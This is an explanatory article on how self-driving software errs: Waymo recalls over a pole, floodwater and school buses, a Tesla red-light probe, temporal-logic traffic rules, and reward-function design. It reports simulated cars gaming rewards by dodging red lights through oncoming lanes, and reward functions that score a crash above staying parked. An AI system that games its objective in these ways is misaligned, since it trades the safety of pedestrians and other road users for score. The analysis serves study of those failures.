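In Tempe the software was wrong about what an object was and where it was going. Software can also misjudge how much it matters to hit an object. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles.

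The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), says that perception could assign a "low damage score" to a pole. It doesn't define the term or give a number, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm a collision would do. The car needs something like this to drive over a bag, because a planner that treated every object as equally important to avoid would stop for leaves. But the car will drive into a pole if it scores the pole as low as a leaf.

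More confidence in the label would not correct this. Suppose the software is 99 per cent sure that the object ahead is a pole, the penalty for braking is 1, and the penalty for hitting the pole should be 200. The expected penalty for carrying on is then 198, so the car stops. If the software instead sets the penalty for hitting the pole at 0.5, the expected penalty for carrying on is about 0.5. That is less than the penalty for braking, so the car hits the pole despite having identified it correctly.

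According to the filing, the low score led to the crash only because the pole was also in the car's intended path and within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the surface the car could drive on, and because there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. A parked car or a dustbin next to the pole might have kept the Waymo away from it by luck, so such an error could be hard to find in ordinary driving.

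Waymo updated both the software and the map, and told The Robot Report that it was correcting "a mapping and software issue". Changing both is sensible, because a correct map edge can protect the car when the damage score is wrong. But a map can only help with permanent objects that somebody has recorded. If workers put up a temporary post overnight, the car has to detect it and give it the right damage score.

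It can be hard for outsiders to tell these errors apart, as a later recall shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024, none of which caused injuries. The filing attributes them to how the car detected the object or how it responded, but doesn't specify which applied to each collision. Better detection would help a car that can't see a chain, but a car that sees the chain and drives on needs a better estimate of what hitting it would do to the car.

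### Water on the road

Floodwater is hard to handle for software that represents its surroundings as objects, because it has no obvious edges, it may look like a wet road, and its most important property, depth, is hard to see. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported that the water carried the car away in the San Antonio area.

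Perception worked at least in part here, since the car detected that the lane might be impassable, but the car responded wrongly. When a car can't tell whether something is a bag or a person, slowing down is often a good compromise because it gives the sensors more time to identify the object. Slowing is less useful for water if the car can't measure the depth from outside and keeps driving towards it. It is the right response to a puddle, but the car needs to stop or turn round for a flood.

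Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it developed a final remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely, but this interim remedy did not enable them to judge the water's depth.

Waymo cars have also made the opposite mistake. FOX 7 Austin reported that in early May another Waymo blocked traffic in Austin at a patch of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble. Those drivers may have judged the depth from the kerb, their knowledge of the street or the car in front. They were using common sense, which sometimes fails, as when people drive into floods.

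Waymo's cars still had trouble with flooded streets after the recall. That May, the company paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of it, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. In Atlanta, a car had driven into a flooded street after Waymo updated its software, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). On 18 November, Waymo cars stopped at flooded streets and junctions in San Francisco and blocked traffic, and the company suspended service there.

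Five days later Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of further storms, and did not say when it would resume, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). With a pause like this, people use a weather forecast to decide whether the cars should drive, instead of leaving the decision to the car. This is probably the safest choice available, but it is very blunt, because passengers lose the service on dry streets as well as wet ones. The cars also still need to handle flooding that no one forecast, such as from a burst water main.

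### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Self-driving software can depend less on labels by dividing the area around the car into small cells and estimating whether each one contains something solid. The car can then avoid an object without knowing whether it is a pole, a fallen wardrobe or a person in a costume. This is a valuable backup for objects that the designers didn't include in their list of labels.

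Treating unidentified objects as occupied space would not have been enough in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software already did this with objects it classed as "other". It ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, and it did not place the woman even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact. An occupancy system must also estimate which way the contents of each cell are moving, which again requires tracking them over time.

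Occupancy alone also doesn't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock, since both fill space. To drive over one and around the other, the car needs some information about what they are. Some hazards barely register as occupied space. A chain across an entrance fills very little, and floodwater can look like a flat, drivable surface.

Another remedy is to combine sensors that fail in different ways. Cameras show colour and texture but need light. Lidar captures shape and works in the dark, and radar measures speed well but gives a coarser picture. If a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one person in 10,000. But heavy rain or a parked van can affect both at once, so the real benefit will be smaller.

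The software also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors mistakes one bag in 100 for a person and misses one person in 100. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it will brake for about two bags in 100. If it brakes only when both do, it will brake for far fewer bags but miss almost two people in 100. Adding a sensor can make both errors less common, but designers still have to choose between more false stops and more missed people.

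Assumptions about what an object is usually like can override a correct measurement. IEEE Spectrum describes how a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The lidar had correctly detected the bus, but the software rejected the lidar data and instead guessed where the back would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Such assumptions help when the view is poor, but they should not outweigh a direct measurement of something solid ahead.

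### Children and people in the dark

A car's perception system may protect children less well than adults. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 25 metres appears about as tall in a camera image as a 1.75-metre adult at 40 metres. If a network needs a certain amount of detail to recognise a person, it will recognise the child 15 metres later, which is just over a second at 30 miles per hour. Higher-resolution cameras and more training examples of children can narrow the gap, but a designer has to measure it first. A detector that finds 99 per cent of pedestrians overall could still miss one child in ten if children make up a small enough share of the pedestrians in the test.

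Darkness affects some sensors more than others. The 2018 Tempe crash allows an unusually clear comparison because radar, lidar and a camera all recorded the same woman. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before, but she became visible in the forward camera footage only about 2 seconds before. By then the car was about 36 metres away, and it needed 42 metres to stop within its software's limits. Investigators found that the street was much easier to see at night than it looked in the dashcam video, and cameras have improved since then. Even so, the crash shows why poor light is a greater concern for cars that rely on cameras alone, as Tesla's do. It also shows why detecting someone early is of little use if the software then loses track of which way they are walking.

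The most relevant figure for current vehicles comes from Waymo, whose data from 170 million driverless miles suggest that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). This is encouraging, and crashes matter more than detection test scores. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and the figure does not separate children from adults or night from day.

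An average like this could hide a large difference between groups. Suppose human drivers hit 1,000 pedestrians over some distance, 100 of them children. A fleet that was 13 times safer would hit about 77 people over the same distance. If eight of those were children, the fleet would be about 13 times safer for children too, but if 50 were, it would be only twice as safe for them. A Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in early 2026, but a single collision can't show which case is closer to the truth. Waymo could answer much of the question by publishing its pedestrian crashes by age group and lighting, alongside human crash rates for the same groups on similar roads.

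## Red lights and their exceptions

A self-driving car has to follow the rules of the road as well as recognise what is around it. To obey red lights, its software must determine which light applies to the car, where to stop, and what to do when the light is broken. These details complicate even "Do not run red lights", which seems like the easiest traffic rule to put into software because it is already law and hardly anyone disagrees with it.

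### What the rule leaves out

Suppose a car in the middle of three lanes is approaching a junction. Its camera picks up a red arrow for the left-turn lane, green lights for the other two lanes and, 100 metres further on, a red light at the next junction. The car should keep going, but the software can work this out only if it has identified which light governs the car's lane. Engineers can record which light governs each lane in the car's map, or train a network to infer it from the positions of the lights and the markings on the road. A map goes out of date when workers put up a temporary signal, and a network can misjudge a junction with an unusual layout.

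The car also needs to know where to stop. Most junctions with signals have a painted line, but it may be worn away or covered by snow. Drivers then stop before the pedestrian crossing or the edge of the road they are about to cross. If the car takes the line's position from a map, it has to know its own position just as accurately, since an error of a metre could leave its front end in the crossing.

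Running a red light means entering the junction on red. It is often legal to still be in the junction when the light is red, because a driver turning left may enter on green, wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and finish the turn after the light changes. The fix suggested for the simulated cars that dodged red lights through the oncoming lane was to penalise a car for being in the junction on red. That would stop the cars dodging the lights, but it would also penalise the driver turning left, and cars trained that way might refuse to enter a junction unless the whole road ahead was clear.

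The exceptions vary from place to place. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it. American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign and a flashing yellow light as a warning to take care. When a traffic light is out, California requires drivers to stop as if every approach had a stop sign. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. A police officer directing traffic overrules the lights.

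### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Researchers often write traffic rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Ordinary logic has symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Temporal logic adds others, including "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U). *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives examples such as "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". A first attempt at the red-light rule might be:

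□((red ∧ behind) → (behind U green))

Here "red" and "green" describe the signal for the car's lane, and "behind" means the car has not yet crossed the stop line. In words, whenever the signal is red and the car is behind the line, the car stays behind the line until the signal is green.

A computer can check this rule against a recorded or planned trajectory one step at a time. Suppose the light turns red at 10 seconds and green at 40. A car that crosses the line at 39.9 seconds breaks the rule, and one that crosses at 40.1 obeys it. A car that crosses at 9.9 seconds also obeys it, even if the driver is still finishing a left turn when the light turns red, because the car is already past the line.

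If the rule said "until not red" instead of "until green", a power cut would release every waiting car at once. A flashing red light would also release a car the first time the lamp went out, perhaps half a second after the car stopped. "Until green" avoids both problems, but it leaves a car waiting forever at a dead signal, so dead signals need a separate rule. The waiting car would also break the "until green" rule without moving, because the standard definition of "until" requires the light to turn green eventually.

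*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides each rule into a premise, which describes the situation, and a conclusion, which sets out what the car must do. Designers can then add exceptions to the premise. If "waved" means that an officer has told the car to go, the rule becomes:

□((red ∧ behind ∧ ¬waved) → (behind U (green ∨ waved)))

One rule can let an officer wave the car through a red light, but an officer may also hold the car back on green, which requires a second rule. The second rule then needs an exception for an officer who walks away without waving anyone through.

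The same paper distinguishes between putting a rule into logical form and giving its terms a precise meaning, which is often harder. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) works on the Highway Code's 14 rules for road junctions. One of them requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. It translates easily into "always" and "until", but almost all of the judgement lies in deciding what counts as a "safe gap". Suppose a car has to travel 15 metres from a standstill to clear a lane, and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. That takes 3.9 seconds, during which another car at 50 km/h covers 54 metres. A gap of 54 metres is therefore just big enough if nobody makes a mistake. Most people would want a larger gap, but the logic doesn't specify how much larger.

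Temporal logic is still useful because writing a rule this precisely exposes gaps before a car reaches the road, and a computer can then check millions of simulated trips against the rule. But the formula relies on perception for the colour of the light, so if the camera mistakes red for green, a car can drive through and pass the check. The basic form of the logic also gives only a yes or no answer, so a car that stops 10 centimetres over the line gets the same failing result as one that crosses at full speed.

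### When the light turns yellow

Stopping for a red light depends on what the car does while the light is still yellow. A car travelling at 50 km/h (31 miles per hour) covers 13.9 metres every second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 46 metres.

During a three-second yellow, the same car would cover about 42 metres if it kept going. If the light turns yellow when the car is between 42 and 46 metres from the line, it can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the light turns red. Traffic engineers call this a *dilemma zone*. A car 44 metres from the line has these choices, each after a one-second delay:

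| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² | Stops 2 metres past the line |
| Brake at 3.2 m/s² | Stops at the line |
| Continue at 50 km/h | Crosses the line 0.2 seconds after the light turns red |
| Accelerate at 1.2 m/s² | Reaches the line as the light turns red, at 58 km/h |

Braking slightly harder is the best choice here. Even at the near edge of the zone, the car needs only about 3.5 metres per second squared, well within what dry tyres can manage. A planner that treats the red light as a hard constraint and comfort as a soft preference would brake this hard. If the planner also had a hard braking limit of 3 metres per second squared, it would have to break either that limit or the red-light rule, so designers should be careful about which preferences they make absolute.

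On ice, the car may have no such option. If the tyres allow only 1.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 78 metres, and a car between 42 and 78 metres from the line can neither stop in time nor reach the line before the light turns red. It can only avoid this by approaching more slowly. On a dry road, slowing to 43 km/h before each signal would also remove the dilemma, and would add about half a second over the last 50 metres. So would reacting in half a second instead of one, which cuts the stopping distance at 50 km/h to 39 metres. A city can remove the dilemma for everybody by making the yellow last 3.3 seconds.

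A human driver who passes ten signals a day won't meet this problem often. The zone is 4.4 metres long, and a car crosses it in 0.3 seconds. If the signal repeats every 90 seconds, the light will turn yellow while the car is in the zone on about one approach in 290. But a fleet that makes 100,000 such approaches a day would face the problem about 350 times, so its engineers have to plan for it.

The planner usually has to estimate how long the yellow will last. If it assumes four seconds and the yellow lasts three, the car may continue from 50 metres away and cross the line 0.6 seconds after the light turns red. If it assumes three seconds and the yellow lasts four, the car will sometimes stop when it could have continued. The second error seems better, unless another vehicle is following too closely to stop.

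Whether a car should stop at a yellow light may also depend on the law. With a four-second yellow, a car 50 metres away could either stop comfortably or enter before the light turns red. Most American states allow it to enter, so a planner designed to save the passenger time would keep going. In Britain, yellow means stop unless the car is so close that stopping might cause an accident, so the same car should stop and the planner needs a different rule.

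### What NHTSA is asking about Teslas

When a self-driving car runs a red light, a witness usually can't tell why. The software may have misread the signal or matched it to the wrong lane. It may have read the signal correctly but had no suitable rule for it, or it may have had the rule but its planner gave priority to something else. A person may also have told the car to go. Engineers have to know which of these happened before they can fix the problem, because a better camera won't help if the software already detected the red light.

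NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the information needed to tell these causes apart. On 7 October 2025, it opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

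Only some of these reports involve red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report described cars that failed to stop fully, failed to stay stopped, or failed to detect and display the right signal. In six other cases, from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured people. Much of the rest of the investigation concerns cars that entered oncoming lanes or went straight from lanes marked for turning.

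Some of the Teslas stopped completely before entering the junction, so they had presumably detected a reason to stop. They may then have responded to another lane's green light, or the planner may have moved the car forward for some other reason. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that its layout or map data was part of the problem. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action there, but similar junctions elsewhere may still cause trouble.

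By 3 December, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62, although publicity about the investigation may explain some of the increase. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include how the system classified the signals, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. These details should distinguish many recognition errors from planning errors. It may be harder to distinguish a missing rule from a bad planning decision, because Tesla has replaced its hand-written driving rules with a neural network.

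The driver is also responsible for stopping a Tesla at a red light, and NHTSA is examining whether the software gives the driver enough time to stop it. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared travels 4 metres in two seconds, so if the driver has relaxed at a red light, the car may be in the pedestrian crossing before the driver reaches the brake.

In December 2025, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA's first formal stage, and the agency had not found a defect. Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The investigation's status since then is unclear. A separate NHTSA investigation of the same software, into glare and other poor visibility, has moved to a later stage called an engineering analysis.

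### Dark signals and police officers

In December 2025, a fire caused a blackout in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026), the cars blocked streets and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. These figures may be unreliable, since the same article misdescribes what a remote assistant told a Waymo car in a later school-bus incident.

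Waymo explained after the blackout that it designs its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. Asking is sensible when a single signal looks dark, since the cause may be glare or a bad camera angle, but it works poorly when hundreds of signals fail together. Suppose 700 cars each ask one question at about the same time, and 70 assistants take 30 seconds over each answer. The last car waits five minutes, and it may have to ask again at the next junction. It would be much quicker for one person to confirm the blackout for every car in the area.

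Even without the delay, a four-way stop requires some common sense. Drivers are supposed to take turns, but at a busy dark junction they may go in pairs, wave each other on or push in. A car that waits until everybody else has clearly stopped could wait for a long time.

In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over junctions where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November.

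The published account doesn't give the exact cause of the car's error, but one possible cause is software that obeys an officer only while the officer is visible. A passing lorry could then make the car go back to obeying the light. A human driver assumes that the officer is still there and that the last instruction still applies. Software can do the same if its rule is to obey an instruction until the officer changes it, but it must then store both the instruction and who gave it.

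### Why Waymo cars drove past school buses

A stopped school bus works like a red light that can appear almost anywhere. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for one when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Cars must stay back until the signals stop, because children may be crossing the road, often from behind the bus.

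On 22 September 2025, an unsupervised Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along the other side (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It passed the bus's crossing arm, near students who were getting off, and then its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

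Atlanta's school district reported six incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's district told Waymo in a letter dated 20 November that it had documented 19 since the school year began. In one of them, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December, the Austin district had counted 20. Nobody was hurt in any of the Atlanta or Austin incidents.

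Waymo explained this behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. The company had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That goal was reasonable, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. But a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

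On this account, the cars recognised the bus and had a rule about stopping for it, but they wrongly predicted what the bus would do and let courtesy override the law. Any human driver knows that a bus with its stop arm out is not about to move, so there is no need to make way for it. The case also shows how a preference can be harmless for a long time and become dangerous when engineers change another part of the software. Testing the new predictions on their own might not have revealed the problem, because it appeared only when the planner acted on them.

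Waymo updated its software so that avoiding blocking a vehicle no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus, in effect ranking the school bus rule higher. It installed the update between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems. The company linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November.

That leaves some incidents without a public explanation. Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed, so any incidents before the release must have had another cause. Austin officials said five of their 19 incidents happened after Waymo told them it had updated the software, according to the Washington Times. Some of those may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but the incident behind the twentieth citation is harder to explain that way.

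Austin's letter asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, until it had finished the updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to, in an email published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. According to the district, Waymo refused. The company pointed to its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This argument has some merit, because many passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses and, by Waymo's figures, crash more often. But Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars, as Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Doing this for a few weeks in one city would have been a modest expense to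 check that the fix worked.

### What happened after the fix

The best-documented incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a question from a Waymo about a school bus's signals. The road had two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no divider, according to the NTSB, so drivers coming the other way also had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo, coming towards the bus, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus before the Waymo sent its question, a fourth passed before the answer arrived, and a fifth followed the Waymo past the bus.

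The November update could not have prevented this, because the car left on a person's advice, not to get out of the bus's way. The software was partly at fault because it needed a person's help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms in good light, and because it relied too readily on the answer. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. A safer rule would keep the car stopped after a "No" while its own cameras showed a stop arm, and send the question to a second person if the wait became long.

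Much less is public about the other incidents. On 14 January, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus on a special-needs route. On 25 March, one passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). Published accounts do not establish whether these cars missed the signals, gave priority to something else or followed bad advice. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents, but School Bus Fleet reported in January 2026 that the agency's detailed report was one to two years away.

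On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, for 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The total is hidden in the public filing. At least 20 of the Atlanta and Austin incidents seem to have happened before that date, so if NHTSA counted them all, more than 20 others happened after it.

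This shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it, since Waymo's fleet has grown and the period after the update is longer. If there were 20 incidents in three months of school before the update and 30 in eight months after it, while the fleet drove twice as many miles a month, incidents per mile would have fallen by about 72 per cent. Even so, Waymo's cars would have passed buses with children getting on or off 30 more times after the company said it had fixed the defect. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, which matter more than the count. If most involved wrong answers from remote assistants, for example, changing the planner's priorities again would do little good.

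Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, because somebody has to record the violation and decide to issue a citation. Still, Austin alone issued 20 in the first three and a half months of the 2025 school year, and Waymo has now gone more than four months of term time without one in any city. Unless school districts have become less strict, that is a large improvement. The lack of citations also suggests that most incidents after the November update happened by the end of March, and that later changes did more to solve the problem than the recall.

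## Speed and safety in a single score

Waymo's cars drove past school buses partly because their software put getting out of a bus's way ahead of staying stopped for it. Any planner needs a method for settling conflicts like this. A common one is to give each consideration a number and add the numbers up. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the considerations into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives the formula

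*R* = *w*₁ × safety + *w*₂ × progress + *w*₃ × comfort + *w*₄ × legality.

Each *w* is a weight, and the planner picks the trajectory with the highest *R* or, with the signs reversed, the lowest cost.

### What a weight means

Imagine a car that has caught up with a cyclist. Its cost function charges 1 for each second of delay, 3 for each uncomfortable jolt, 10 for each traffic offence and 1,000,000 for a collision, multiplied by the probability of one. With invented numbers, three trajectories might compare like this:

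| Trajectory | Delay (seconds) | Jolts | Offences | Collisions per million attempts | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squeeze past at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Brake hard, then overtake with plenty of room | 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Follow the cyclist to the next junction | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 21 |

The planner brakes and then overtakes. If the designers raise the collision weight to 10 million, the totals become 210, 49 and 30, and the car follows the cyclist instead. The car switches from overtaking to following at a weight of about 3.7 million.

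The weights therefore determine how much of one harm the car will accept to avoid another. Since a second of delay has a weight of 1, a collision weight of 3.7 million makes one collision count as much as about six weeks of delay. With a weight of 10 for an offence, the car will break a traffic law to save 11 seconds if nothing else is at stake. Any finite weight allows trades like this, which is one reason to use hard constraints for some rules.

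A score without weights still sets an exchange rate between safety and progress. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the designs they reviewed add the terms together unweighted, and they object that this gives safety and progress the same weight. In practice, the exchange rate depends on the units. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 10 for a collision, a collision cancels out 10 metres of progress.

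### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues checked whether the exchange rates in published research made sense. They reviewed 19 papers on *reinforcement learning* for driving, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. They studied 10 of the papers closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its task and reward, so they wrote to the researchers behind them.

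In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included points for driving habits as well as for outcomes such as arriving safely, a practice called *reward shaping*. It is tempting because the outcome of a drive is often clear only at the end, and software learns faster from frequent feedback. The rewarded habits included staying in the middle of the lane, overtaking, steering straight and keeping the turn signal off. Most of these are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained cars in a racing game, noticed that the cars did not take the best racing line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

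Trading one outcome for another can be reasonable, such as when a car arrives slightly later to save a lot of fuel, provided the score weights time and fuel correctly. But nobody benefits if a car takes more risk to stay in the middle of its lane.

The line between habits and outcomes isn't always clear. Knox and colleagues considered two other papers borderline, one of them because it rewarded keeping to the right, which the law requires in some American states. Shaping can also be harmless, since some methods provably leave the best behaviour unchanged. However, none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

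Knox and colleagues then compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed this comparison (collisions seem to have been impossible in the tenth paper's task), and seven of those nine scored the drive that ended in a crash higher.

The reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019, for example, combines speed and safety in a single score. At the highest-scoring speed of 5 metres per second, the car gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10 points, which the car regains in about a metre of driving. Knox and colleagues calculate that on a trip of 125 metres, crashing halfway scores about 600 points, while staying parked until time runs out scores −50.

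One of the seven reward functions came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. For many of the others, Knox and colleagues had to assume details such as the length of the trip. They expect other assumptions to give the same rankings, which seems likely given gaps as large as 650 points.

### How large a crash penalty has to be

Ranking a parked car above one that is sure to crash is a very low standard. Knox and colleagues also calculated the *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked.

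Take a 10-kilometre trip on which the car earns 1 point per kilometre, and let *C* be the penalty for a crash halfway. A completed trip scores 10, a crashed trip scores 5 − *C*, and staying parked scores 0. If the car completes a proportion *p* of its trips, driving and staying parked tie when

10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 − *C*) = 0, or equivalently *p* / (1 − *p*) = (*C* − 5) / 10.

The left side of the second equation is the number of completed trips for each crash. Each completed trip covers 10 kilometres, and the crashed trip adds 5, so the distance driven per crash is

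10 × (*C* − 5) / 10 + 5 = *C* kilometres.

The car earns one point per kilometre and loses *C* points per crash, so it breaks even at one crash every *C* kilometres. If the designers want at least 500,000 kilometres between crashes, the penalty must be at least 500,000 times the reward for a kilometre. Even with a penalty of 100, a car that crashes every 101 kilometres scores better than one that stays parked. With a penalty below 5, so does a car that is certain to crash after 5 kilometres.

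Other terms in the formula also affect the break-even distance. If a car loses 10 points for leaving its passenger waiting at home, the distance falls to (*C* − 5) / 2 kilometres. A crash penalty of 500,000 then allows a crash about every 250,000 kilometres. A designer who adds a penalty for failing to serve passengers therefore also lowers the safety standard, perhaps without noticing.

None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. They made this rough estimate by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37 to account for alcohol. The seven functions that favoured the halfway crash set no limit on crashes. The strictest of the nine, from a paper on driving through crowds, broke even at about one crash per kilometre, which is 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate.

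This comparison is somewhat unfair because the only two functions that set any limit were for trips of about 40 and 20 metres, through crowds or across junctions, where a car has more chances to hit something per kilometre than on an open road. The human figures also cover only crashes reported to the police. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Per trip, the two functions broke even at one crash in 26 and one in six, rates that would be unacceptable for a taxi.

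The indifference point is the worst driving that still scores as well as staying parked. It does not predict how a trained car will drive. Driving with fewer crashes usually scores higher, so software that learns well may end up much safer than the indifference point.

Designers could choose the penalty less arbitrarily by expressing everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger, the penalty for killing someone should be 11.6 million times the reward for a kilometre. A scraped bumper might cost $1,000, so a single penalty for all collisions is too crude. Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise designs that penalise a gentle bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

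Some choices remain difficult even when the score is in money. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert these into one unit. Progress is also hard to score. If a car earns the same amount for each kilometre, one that always abandons its passenger halfway scores as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second.

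### Learners that refuse to move

A practical objection to heavy crash penalties is that they can stop the software from learning to drive. Suppose the penalty is 500,000 points and software that is still learning crashes every 2 kilometres. It then loses about 250,000 points per kilometre, so it learns to stay parked. That is the correct response to its bad driving, but it gives the software no more practice. Even if the software somehow became 100 times better and crashed only every 200 kilometres, driving would still score far worse than staying parked. A small penalty lets the software keep driving and learning.

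Knox and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The software could start with reasonably good driving instead of learning from nothing. Alternatively, designers could start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value they want. This is a form of reward shaping, but it does no lasting harm because the temporary penalty is gone by the end of training.

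They also argue that a permanently low penalty is a poor solution. A penalty that discourages crashes without stopping a beginner from driving will generally be too low once the software drives well. And the reward function should describe what people want from the car, which doesn't depend on how well it currently drives.

These replies are convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues left testing them to later research. There is a real risk that a learner won't move, and *DriveMind* (2025) describes cars that almost stopped moving when the reward penalized collisions but didn't reward progress. That failure has a simpler cause, since staying still earns the best possible score under such a reward, however skilled the driver. Rewarding progress fixes it, but doesn't help a beginner facing a penalty of 500,000.

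### Driving in circles and waiting at green lights

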